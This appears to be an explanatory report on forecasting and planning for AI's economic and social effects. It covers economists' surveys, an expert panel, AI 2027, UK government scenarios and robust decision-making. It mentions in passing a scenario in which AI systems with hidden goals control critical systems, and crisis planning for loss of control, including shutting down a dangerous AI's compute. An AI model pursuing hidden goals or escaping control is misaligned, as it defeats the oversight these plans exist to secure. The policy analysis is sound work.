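| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025.

The economists' 2.5 percent is close to recent growth, although they think AI will probably make at least moderate progress. Their forecasts for 2025 to 2029 show how these views fit together. The median was 2.0 percent growth if progress is slow, 2.6 percent if it is moderate and 3.3 percent if it is rapid. Weighting these figures by the scenarios' probabilities gives:

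0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 = 2.5

The overall forecast is modest mainly because economists expect even rapid AI progress to add little more than a percentage point to growth. Their most common reason was that past technologies took decades to raise productivity. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of chips and energy.

Even so, 2.5 percent is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison. Small differences in growth also compound, so on the economists' figures, rapid progress would make the American economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than in their unconditional forecast. The economists were also much less sure about growth under rapid progress. The median economist's 80 percent range for that scenario ran from 1 to 7 percent a year around 2050.

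The labour forecasts imply about 10 million fewer American jobs by 2050 if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. Karger and colleagues calculated this number by multiplying the gap in participation, 55.0 percent in the rapid scenario against 59.2 percent in the slow one, by the adult population. Attributing the whole difference to AI assumes that the two scenarios differ only in AI, which the researchers acknowledge may not be true. For example, a war that cut off the supply of chips could slow AI and also put people out of work, and the gap would then include the war's effects.

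The 3.5 percent is also far below the roughly 30 percent annual growth that some writers think advanced AI could produce. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stuck too closely to past data, which the survey displayed prominently next to each question. That is a serious concern when forecasting something without precedent, but the simple rules in the 2022 tournament also relied on past data and beat most people.

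Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts rarely help officials because they don't show how a decision would change the outcome. Karger and colleagues therefore also asked about the effects of six policies. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected generous support for retraining to raise labor force participation in 2030 by one percentage point and growth by 0.2 points. The median forecast for a universal basic income of $1,000 a month was a two-point drop in participation and no change in growth. Nobody can fully score these forecasts, because researchers will observe the United States either with a policy or without it, but not both.

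### Disagreement about pace and about effects

Two economists may forecast different growth because they disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what it will do to the economy. Karger and colleagues separated these by splitting up the variance of all the forecasts taken together. They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters:

| Forecaster | Probability of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
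|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8% | 2% |
| B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% |

The calculation begins by averaging the two forecasters' growth figures within each scenario, giving more weight to whoever considers that scenario more likely. The averages are 7.6 percent if progress is rapid and 2.24 percent otherwise.

To isolate disagreement about pace, suppose both forecasters accepted these averages and differed only in their probabilities. A would expect growth of 0.4 × 7.6 + 0.6 × 2.24, or about 4.4 percent, and B would expect about 2.8 percent. The variance between those two numbers is 0.65. Disagreement about effects is the variance between their growth figures within each scenario, which are 8 and 6 percent in one and 2 and 2.4 percent in the other. With the same weights, it comes to 0.19. The total variance is 6.05, and the rest comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will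 happen and how much the economy will grow in it.

| Source of variance | Imaginary forecasters | Economists' growth forecasts for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters' own uncertainty | 86% | 84% |
| Disagreement about pace | 11% | 0.3% |
| Disagreement about effects | 3% | 16% |

Unlike the imaginary forecasters, who disagree mostly about pace, the real economists disagree almost entirely about effects. Their disagreement about effects has a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points of growth, compared with less than 0.1 for pace. The pattern was the same for wealth inequality, unemployment and labour force participation, where disagreement about effects accounts for 40 percent of the variance by 2050.

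The pace of progress contributes very little, partly because most of these economists think it has little effect on growth. If rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to growth, then raising its probability from 7 to 20 percent, the range spanned by the middle half of the economists' estimates, raises expected growth by little more than a tenth of a point. The same difference in probability would matter much more among people who expected rapid progress to double or triple growth.

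The method also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement about which is more likely counts as disagreement about effects. This probably doesn't overturn the result, because economists' growth forecasts for the two scenarios differed by only 0.6 percentage points. Their probabilities for slow progress ranged widely, from 17 to 60 percent for the middle half, but moving from one end of that range to the other would change expected growth by about a quarter of a point.

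Tom Cunningham (2025) had reached the opposite conclusion, that people who disagree about AI and growth mainly disagree about AI. Each finding could be correct for a different group. Some people in the AI industry expect systems far beyond the rapid scenario, and few of them may have taken the survey. A more impressive model may change few academic economists' minds about growth. Evidence on how quickly firms reorganise around AI would bear more directly on their disagreement.

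### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Most surveys question different people each time, so researchers can't easily tell whether a change in the results reflects changed opinions or different respondents. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to survey the same people monthly for three years. The panel includes 339 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Disagreement accounted for a much smaller share of the variation in the economists' forecasts of growth.

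In the first survey, in the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to estimate how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. They used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The institute repeated the question in the eighth survey, in April and May 2026. Among panelists who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. About three-quarters stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15 percent went up by more than one level and 11 percent went down by more than one. The average rise is small, and the levels are too vague for anyone to score the forecasts precisely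 in 2040.

The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon is much easier to check. In the eighth survey, the experts' median forecast was that the longest horizon at 80 percent success would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, only 18 minutes below the median forecast for the end of the year.

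The panel's forecast of a rise from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.4 hours at the end of December implies doubling about every seven months, which is METR's long-run rate. Doubling every 4.3 months, the rate METR had found for models since 2023, would have given a forecast of nearly six hours. The experts may therefore have used a sensible method of extrapolation but the wrong period. By September the most advanced models had an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours on the estimate that Naam used, almost eight times the panel's forecast. That estimate is unreliable, but the forecast was almost certainly too low.

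The same survey's widely reported median date for AGI, 2050, assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80 percent probability. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Without the assumption, the probability of AGI reaches 50 percent only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts put the conditional probability at 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, so the unconditional median would be in the late 2050s.

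The ninth survey asked panelists about several harms that could arrive while people still control AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62 percent probability to AI causing an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Experts also expected Americans to report $70 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if AI progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow. This cybercrime forecast is among the most useful in the panel because the FBI publishes a figure each year, so people can check the trend before 2031.

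Even a concrete question can exclude a closely related event. In the ninth survey, the median expert gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, so someone who expected governments to start intervening soon gets no credit for being largely right.

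### A disputed question

The panel's first report misstated what its experts had predicted. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, much like those in the economists' survey, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent of panelists, but the institute published this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

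Critics objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose two experts both answer 25 percent. One thinks there is a one-in-four chance that every panelist will call progress rapid and a three-in-four chance that none will. The other is sure that the evidence will be mixed and that a quarter of the panel will call progress rapid. The first expert gives rapid progress a 25 percent chance of winning the vote, while the second gives it almost none. Nobody can work out these probabilities from the experts' identical answers.

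The institute accepted the point and revised the report in late 2025. The report now describes the 23 percent as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. A co-author defended asking experts to predict the panel's later judgement, because this lets the institute reward accurate answers to a question that no official statistic can settle. Answers to the panel's AGI question can be rewarded in the same way, but that question avoids the confusion because experts gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree.

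Critics also disliked the choice of scenarios. Even the slow one required considerable progress, including household robots, so people who expected less had no lower option. The author replied that "best match" covers outcomes outside the three descriptions, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. This resolves the logical problem, but it means that people who chose the same scenario could expect very different futures. The economists' survey has the same problem, although its respondents did give probabilities.

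### How wording moved the dates in surveys of AI researchers

The most cited dates for very advanced AI come from a series of surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The researchers asked about full automation in two ways. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and their answers gave a date of 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their answers gave 2116, 69 years later.

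This gap is hard to justify. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap, because both versions told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest that some respondents may have ignored that instruction, or that considering particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before answering about all occupations may have affected their answers. The gap exceeded sixty years in all three surveys, so it isn't a fluke of one sample.

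The format of the answer affected the forecasts too. Half of the respondents named the years by which they thought an event would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task, the first group put the 50 percent mark 17 years away, in 2040, and the second group put it 34 years away, in 2057. The headline date of 2047 gives the two formats equal weight, but nobody knows which one produces more accurate forecasts.

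Grace and colleagues also had to fit a curve to each person's three answers to get a complete forecast, and then averaged the curves. When people give probabilities only for the next 50 years, a date such as 2116 depends partly on the shape of the fitted curve.

Changes between surveys are more informative than the dates, because most of the wording stayed the same. From 2016 to 2022, the date for all tasks moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. By 2023 it had moved 13 years earlier, and the date for all occupations had moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The researchers' forecasts for 32 narrower milestones changed much less, moving only one year earlier on average.

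In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one of its kind, so anyone who quotes its 2047 forecast is quoting opinions from autumn 2023. Later forecasts already differ from some of those opinions. The researchers surveyed expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top journal, and 27 years, or until about 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the famous Millennium Prize problems. In 2025, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The panel therefore expected such a result at least a decade sooner, although its question also counted AI that only helped.

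## Scenarios and planning without a trusted forecast

Experts' estimates of when very advanced AI will arrive can shift by decades when researchers reword the question, but a ministry can't wait for forecasters to agree before it decides on training courses or emergency powers. Planners often use scenarios instead, which are detailed descriptions of possible futures. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and people can score it once they know the outcome. A scenario can be useful even if it never comes true, because it helps planners prepare for what might happen.

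### Two scenarios for human agency

Lempert (2019) wrote two scenarios, *Bezos World Or Levelers*, for Parson and colleagues' UCLA collection. Both are about human agency, meaning people's ability to make real choices about their own lives and their society.

In Bezos World, present trends continue until about 2050. Machines do the work and provide great comfort, but the few people and firms that own them hold most of the wealth and power, and most other people no longer matter economically. In Levelers, AI also brings abundance, but most people work for themselves. A small team that wants to build a car uses software to find people with the skills it lacks and rents 3D manufacturing facilities. Drivers and passengers find each other through competing databases rather than a company like Uber.

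Both scenarios rely on AI's ability to lower transaction costs, such as the effort of finding partners and coordinating their work, which economists use to explain why firms exist. Lowering these costs doesn't determine who benefits. A company can use easier coordination to replace employees with contractors and then with machines, or independent workers can use it to do without the company. Even a perfect forecast of AI capabilities would therefore not be enough to predict which scenario to expect.

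Lempert gives neither scenario a probability. He offers Levelers as a future that some people might want, and leaves open which policies would bring it about and whether it would last. Levelers might need a strong government that breaks up data and network monopolies. Lempert suggests things to try now, such as funding AI designed to help people make their own decisions and testing it in a few industries, but he doesn't show that Levelers is achievable.

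### "AI 2027" and its grades

"AI 2027", a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, follows a fictional company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. It has two endings, depending on whether the developers slow down. Readers can grade it like a forecast because it includes many numbers and dates.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the quantitative measures had been about 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted. If that ratio held, an event predicted for April 2027, 24 months after the scenario's publication, would take 37 months and arrive in May 2028.

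The grade depends partly on estimates of where things stood at the start. One measure was how much AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project said its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025, although it believed the speed-up had grown significantly in between. The original estimate must therefore have been too high, and the scenario arguably got too harsh a grade on this measure. The grading also stopped at the end of 2025, before Claude Opus 4.6. By November 2026, the group's forecasters again expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, as in the scenario.

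*AI 2027 Tracker*, a tally posted on LessWrong in April 2026, counted predictions instead of measuring pace. Of 53 predictions, it rated 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule and ten as on track, though an "on track" rating is itself a forecast. Together these make up 51 percent. Four were behind, 13 were only emerging and nine were not yet testable. Excluding the emerging and not-yet-testable predictions, 27 of 31, or 87 percent, were on schedule or better.

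A story this detailed is very unlikely to come true as a whole. If it consisted of ten independent steps, each 80 percent likely, the chance of all ten happening would be about 11 percent. Planners can still use it to ask, for example, who in government would find out if a company's AI began doing most of the company's research.

### Five British scenarios for 2030

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives civil servants five futures in which to test their policies, without estimating how likely each one is. The office developed its first set of scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They identified five factors that were important and highly uncertain, such as AI's capability and how far countries would cooperate. Two extreme outcomes for each factor gave 32 possible combinations. The office removed the implausible or incoherent ones, leaving a shortlist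 of 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

For the 2026 set, the office made job losses a separate factor from adoption, since people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. It scored each of the resulting six factors from 1 to 5 and rewrote the scenarios:

| Scenario | AI's abilities by 2030 | Effect on workers | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Losses limited to certain jobs and sectors | Safeguards contain most harms |
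| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Considerable losses | Widespread malicious use |
| Augmented Growth | As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | Some losses, many new jobs | International standards keep most systems secure |
| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | AI displaces a large share of office workers | Systems are generally safe |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Widespread losses | AI systems with hidden goals control critical systems |

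The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have similar AI but very different effects on workers, so a department that uses both can't treat a forecast of AI's abilities as a forecast of unemployment. The scenarios also leave out any action by the British government, so a department can add its own policy and ask what would change.

Five scenarios cover only a few of the possibilities, since six factors with two outcomes each have 64 combinations. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that highly capable AI could coexist with low adoption, but it generally assumes in its scenarios that better AI leads to more use. A retraining scheme could work in all five scenarios and still fail in a future they don't cover.

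### Robust decision-making step by step

Robust decision-making, which Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, uses computers to test policies in far more futures than people can write stories about. It looks for policies that do acceptably in most of those futures.

Much policy analysis follows what Lempert calls "predict-then-act", in which experts settle on one view of the future and then look for the best policy for it. This works badly under deep uncertainty, when experts can't agree on one view. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that relying on predictions then can also undermine trust. In robust decision-making, analysts start with the policies and look for the futures in which each would fail. People who expect different futures may still be able to agree on what to do.

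*Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) illustrates the method with a study of California's water supply by David Groves and Lempert. They listed 24 policies, each a different mix of new supply projects and efficiency improvements, and started with the one that looked best on the state's own forecast of demand. They counted this policy as failing in a given future if another would have been cheaper by more than a set amount.

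Next they generated 500 futures by sampling combinations of the 16 uncertain inputs to their water demand model, including population growth, from across the plausible ranges. They then calculated the cost of every policy in every future, producing 12,000 results.

Scenario discovery uses an algorithm to look for simple rules that separate the futures where a policy fails from those where it succeeds. For the state's preferred policy, it produced two groups of failures, which could be described with only three of the 16 inputs. The policy built too much supply in "Soft Landing" and too little in "Rapid Growth".

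The two groups contained 75 percent of all the failures, but only 61 percent of the futures in "Rapid Growth" were failures. Simple rules like these are somewhat less accurate, but officials can understand them and know what to watch for. The last step is to design a policy that does better under those conditions and run the analysis again.

A study of retraining for clerical workers could follow the same steps. Its uncertain inputs might include AI's rate of improvement, how quickly firms adopt it, and how many displaced clerks find other work. Suppose the analysis showed that waiting fails whenever most firms adopt AI within three years, however fast AI improves after that. Officials could then focus on adoption instead of arguing about AI's rate of improvement.

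### A worked example

This example compares three invented policies across three futures. The ministry can pay for retraining now, wait, or prepare a programme that starts if a signpost shows that firms are replacing clerks. Each cost, in millions, includes the policy and the harm it fails to prevent. The number in brackets is the regret, which is how much more the policy costs than the best one for that future.

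| Policy | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 30 (30) | 30 (0) | 40 (0) | 30 |
| Wait | 0 (0) | 40 (10) | 120 (80) | 80 |
| Prepare, with a signpost | 10 (10) | 30 (0) | 60 (20) | 20 |

One common rule is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Here that means preparing, although it is not the sole best policy in any of the three futures.

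This result depends on the signpost triggering in time. If it triggers late and preparing costs 100 under rapid progress, the maximum regret from preparing rises to 60, compared with 30 for acting now. Preparing has the lower maximum regret only if it costs less than 70 under rapid progress. The ministry may therefore gain more from checking its signpost's reliability than from a better forecast.

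Even imprecise forecasts can help at the end of this process. With the costs in the table, preparing has a lower expected cost than acting now whenever slow progress is more likely than rapid progress. With the average probabilities from Karger and colleagues' survey of economists, the expected cost is about 26 for preparing, 31 for acting now and 36 for waiting. If the signpost fires late, the expected cost of preparing rises to about 32, slightly more than that of acting now.

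### Adaptive plans and signposts

An adaptive plan is one that changes when a signpost appears. Helgeson describes one that researchers drew up for Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport. The basic plan was to get more out of the existing runways and start work on a new one. The new runway would certainly make noise, so the plan included insulation or compensation for residents from the start. The national airline might move its main hub to Paris, so the airport would attract other carriers as protection. Managers would also monitor emissions from planes using Schiphol and raise landing fees for the dirtiest planes if emissions rose more than 10 percent.

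Sarma and colleagues at RAND recommend a similar approach to AI. They compare it to defence planning for a crisis over Taiwan, which officials prepare for even if they consider it unlikely. Their two example triggers for rethinking plans that assume slow progress are AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own and AI substantially automating more than 50 percent of AI research.

Neither trigger is precise enough to use as it stands. The software trigger doesn't specify how well defined the projects must be or how often AI must succeed, so the examples that Cotra cited in March 2026 might already have met it. The research trigger is even vaguer, because officials could reach different conclusions depending on whether they measured tasks, hours or the importance of the work.

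Sarma and colleagues also advise against "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. They point out that AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated difficult benchmarks without dramatic change in policy. People dispute what a threshold means when AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. They therefore intend their triggers to prompt a reassessment. This avoids locking officials into a bad response, but it also lets them reassess and do nothing.

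*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry of scenarios to strengthen commitments. AI companies' safety policies already contain triggers, but each company decides its own response, and other organisations may not know what it will do in a crisis. In the registry, AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would record what they would do in each scenario and when. They could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act.

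Badly set triggers can raise false alarms, which damage the system's credibility and create pressure to relax it, or miss real dangers, which lets harm build up. Mengesha also cites experiments in which players must all contribute to prevent a disaster. When they don't know where the danger threshold lies, cooperation collapses, even among players who want it to succeed.

A signpost is also useless if no response is ready when it is reached. Labour ministries that wait for job losses before they act may respond too late. Sarma and colleagues note that retraining capacity, better unemployment insurance and benefits that move with workers between jobs take years to legislate and set up. They prioritise investments that would be worthwhile on any timeline, such as technical expertise within government and the ability to evaluate AI systems.

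Preparation also has drawbacks. Premature rules can favour large companies over new ones and discourage useful research, and nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued because of them. Sarma and colleagues warn that officials can use the danger of being unprepared to justify almost any amount of precautionary spending.

### Planning for AI crises

Governments can also start planning from what they would need to be able to do in a crisis. Influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations didn't anticipate a disease that spreads through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) uses this example to argue for building capabilities that would help in many different crises, which defence and homeland security planners call capability-based planning. One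 such government capability is being able to shut down the computing power that a dangerous AI system is using.

Mengesha and colleagues collected scenarios of four types: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. To get a varied set, they chose three yes-or-no features for each type, such as whether somebody intends the harm, and looked for scenarios with different combinations. They also listed 65 government capabilities and began rating each one in each of 28 scenarios. The ratings cover whether the capability is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it works, and how much harm it does to others.

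In a pilot with 13 of the 65 capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule for setting priorities. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities decisive enough to stop the crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32 percent, the highest share. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, so a government that lacked any one of those 12 might fail.

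Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the ranking holds up in a full study, governments could act before they agree on how much risk to accept. But the rules agree partly because most of them use the same effectiveness ratings. The team assigned those ratings itself and rated no capability more than twice, so the ranking is only an illustration. Their most practical advice, which depends less on the ranking, is that governments should decide now which institution would lead in each type of crisis and check their contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators.

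The pilot applies some principles of robust decision-making, but it uses people's ratings, whereas a full study would calculate each policy's results. Nobody appears to have published a full study of this kind on AI policy. The AI Futures Model comes close in one respect, since its makers have used many simulations to compare different delays to AI development. But the published comparison gives median delays and doesn't identify the conditions under which each policy fails.

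A full study would be harder for AI than for water, because economists disagree about even the basics of how AI affects the economy. Analysts could treat that disagreement as another uncertain input. They would test each policy in one model where AI has small, one-off effects and another where AI speeds up its own development, and look for policies that do acceptably in both.

### Objections and replies

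Analysts who don't forecast still have to decide which futures to include. The US government once used 15 scenarios for emergency planning, and 12 of them involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Leaving out probabilities doesn't remove this bias. If 20 of 28 scenarios were about loss of control, a capability that helped only in those would still score 71 percent. Mengesha and colleagues concede that the choice of scenarios in their library implicitly weights the results. They respond by declaring in advance which features must vary across the scenarios, so that critics can see the bias and propose others.

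Standard decision theory is a method for choosing a row from a finished table, like the one in the retraining example. Helgeson defends robust decision-making because it gives people a method for drawing up the table. He argues that this step accounts for more of the difficulty as uncertainty deepens.

One of his examples is Boston's water supply, where analysts asked which combinations of temperature and rainfall would stop the system from meeting demand with 95 percent reliability. Climate scientists then only had to judge how likely a "too dry" future was, which is easier to do credibly than a detailed forecast. The disadvantage is that "too dry" covers both a slight shortfall and a disastrous one.

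Dividing futures in this way also favours a particular point of view, because the dividing line depends on the policy that analysts start with. In the California study, a different starting policy could have produced different groups of futures. Analysts can respond by repeating the analysis with other starting policies. Helgeson notes that doing so fits poorly with the usual assumption in decision theory that people should settle on a single description of the problem before they choose.

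The retraining example has a similar weakness, because regret depends on which policies are on the list. If ministers rule out waiting, the cheapest policy under slow progress costs 10 instead of 0. Acting now and preparing then tie, each with a largest regret of 20, although neither policy's costs have changed. Ministers should have more confidence in a policy that comes out best under several reasonable ways of setting up the problem. If those setups favour different policies, ministers know that the choice depends on their judgement.

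Extreme futures can also determine the result. Suppose an analyst adds a catastrophe in which acting now costs 100, preparing costs 200 and waiting costs 400. The maximum regret for preparing rises to 100, so acting now becomes the option with the lowest maximum regret, however improbable the catastrophe is.

Analysts can avoid this by using a less extreme standard. Helgeson describes a study of reservoirs upstream of Hanoi in which researchers judged each way of operating the reservoirs by its tenth-worst result in 1,000 simulations. Ministers can also ask how likely the catastrophe would have to be to change their decision. If they consider slow progress 20 percentage points more likely than rapid progress, preparing has the lower expected cost as long as the probability of the catastrophe is below 4 percent. They still have to make a judgement about probability, but a much simpler one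 than a full forecast.

Fast progress is the most serious problem for signposts. Suppose a ministry needs 18 months to set up a programme and wants it ready when AI reaches a time horizon of 320 hours, or about two months of full-time work. This table shows the horizon at which the signpost would have to fire:

| Doubling time of the horizon | Horizon at which the signpost must fire |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 54 hours |
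| 4.3 months | 18 hours |
| 3.6 months | 10 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so at the fastest of these rates the signpost should have been triggered by then. METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable for much of the year, so if officials had chosen either of the higher thresholds, they might not have noticed in time that it had been crossed.

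Sarma and colleagues accept that on the shortest timelines, many of their recommended preparations would not be ready in time. They advise starting immediately and prioritizing what officials can do quickly. A ministry can also do the slow parts of a plan before the signpost appears. In the retraining example, suppose it spends an extra 5 million in every future to pass the necessary law and hire trainers early, and this reduces the total cost of a late signpost from 100 to 65. Preparing would then cost 15, 35 and 65 in the three futures. Its largest regret would be 25, which is again lower than the largest regret from acting now.

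## What speculation can establish when outcomes cannot be checked

A ministry that chooses an early indicator of clerical job losses will know within a few years whether it chose well. Today's claims about AI and the courts of 2060 cannot be checked in time for the answer to be useful, and a correct forecast of human extinction could never be checked because no one would be alive to do it. Most of the literature on claims that cannot be checked in time is about extinction, which lies beyond the intermediate range, so its arguments may apply less strongly to milder changes.

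### Forecasts without a track record

People become good at forecasting when they quickly learn whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, argued that people who predict human-level AI get almost no feedback of this kind. They examined a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor had given a range.

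The predictions often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed, and these showed much the same pattern. One explanation is that predicting AI in about 20 years makes the predictor's work seem important, with no risk of embarrassment for most of their career. The data did not support another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

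The study's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the database had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each person arrived at a prediction, so some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, counted as both experts and non-experts. They accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions:

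| Group | Human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, but this may only mean that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. Sarma and colleagues still quoted the original finding in 2026. Neither the lack of feedback nor the preference for dates about 20 years away depends on that finding, and the preference appears in every group except "others". AI Impacts, a research project that has also studied these predictions, considers them less reliable than many other kinds but still potentially fairly informative.

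Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI rest on personal judgement. Insurers can justify a probability with records of similar drivers, and astronomers can use physics to estimate the risk from asteroids, but extinction by AI has no similar past cases, and no comparable theory covers AI and the people who govern it. Personal judgements of this risk vary enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at almost zero.

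A good record on other questions doesn't show whose judgement to trust about rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 1 percent to events whose true probability is one in a million, and the penalty for each forecast is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Each overestimate then adds only about 0.0001 to the total penalty. Saying 51 percent instead of 50 about a single everyday event that then happens reduces the penalty by 0.0099, which offsets about a hundred overestimates. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except for never going below 1 percent. They calculate that, under this scoring rule, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

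This argument is much weaker for intermediate-range impacts. The displacement of a quarter of a country's clerks is not a one-in-a-million event, it has precedents in earlier automation, and people will be there to see whether it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think policymakers can use forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, but they worry that a question precise enough to score may no longer be the one people care about. In 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams.

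They also argue that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Their principle that governments must be able to justify burdensome restrictions to the public supports demanding good evidence before imposing them, but it doesn't show that the risk is low.

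### Theories that fit the same data

More data may not settle a dispute between theories that make the same predictions about the present, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Suppose a clerk's job consists of ten tasks, and AI can do six of them. One theory is that employers need clerks as long as any task requires a person, so employment holds steady until AI can do all ten, then collapses. Another is that cheaper clerical work creates new tasks for people as fast as AI takes over the old ones, so employment never collapses. Both theories predict steady employment while AI can do six to nine of the tasks, so employment figures from that period can't show which is right.

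AI's small economic effects so far fit both sides of the dispute over the J-curve. Sarma and colleagues point out that capability is similarly hard to interpret, since an AI that surpasses people in 80 percent of domains may be close to AGI or far from it, depending on what the remaining 20 percent require. They also suggest that forecasters may not agree on what counts as evidence, in which case the disagreement might last until somebody finds a better way to frame the question.

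Researchers can look for cases where the theories already make different predictions. In the example, they could study a small occupation in which AI can already do all ten tasks, or count the new tasks that clerks have taken on. Armstrong and Sotala propose another test, asking whether a theory would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. They applied it to the economist Robin Hanson's model, which predicts another economic revolution from the dates of past ones, and found that the model conflicted with many plausible assumptions about how technology and society develop. The test reveals a theory's assumptions but can't show whether the theory is true.

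### Stories with many steps

Speculation about AI often takes the form of a story. For example, a company builds a capable agent, firms adopt it, clerks lose their jobs, tax revenue falls, and the government cuts costs by letting AI make more of its decisions. The probabilities of independent steps multiply, as they do in "AI 2027", so if each of these five steps is 80 percent likely, the whole story is only 33 percent likely. People may easily overestimate its probability because each step sounds likely.

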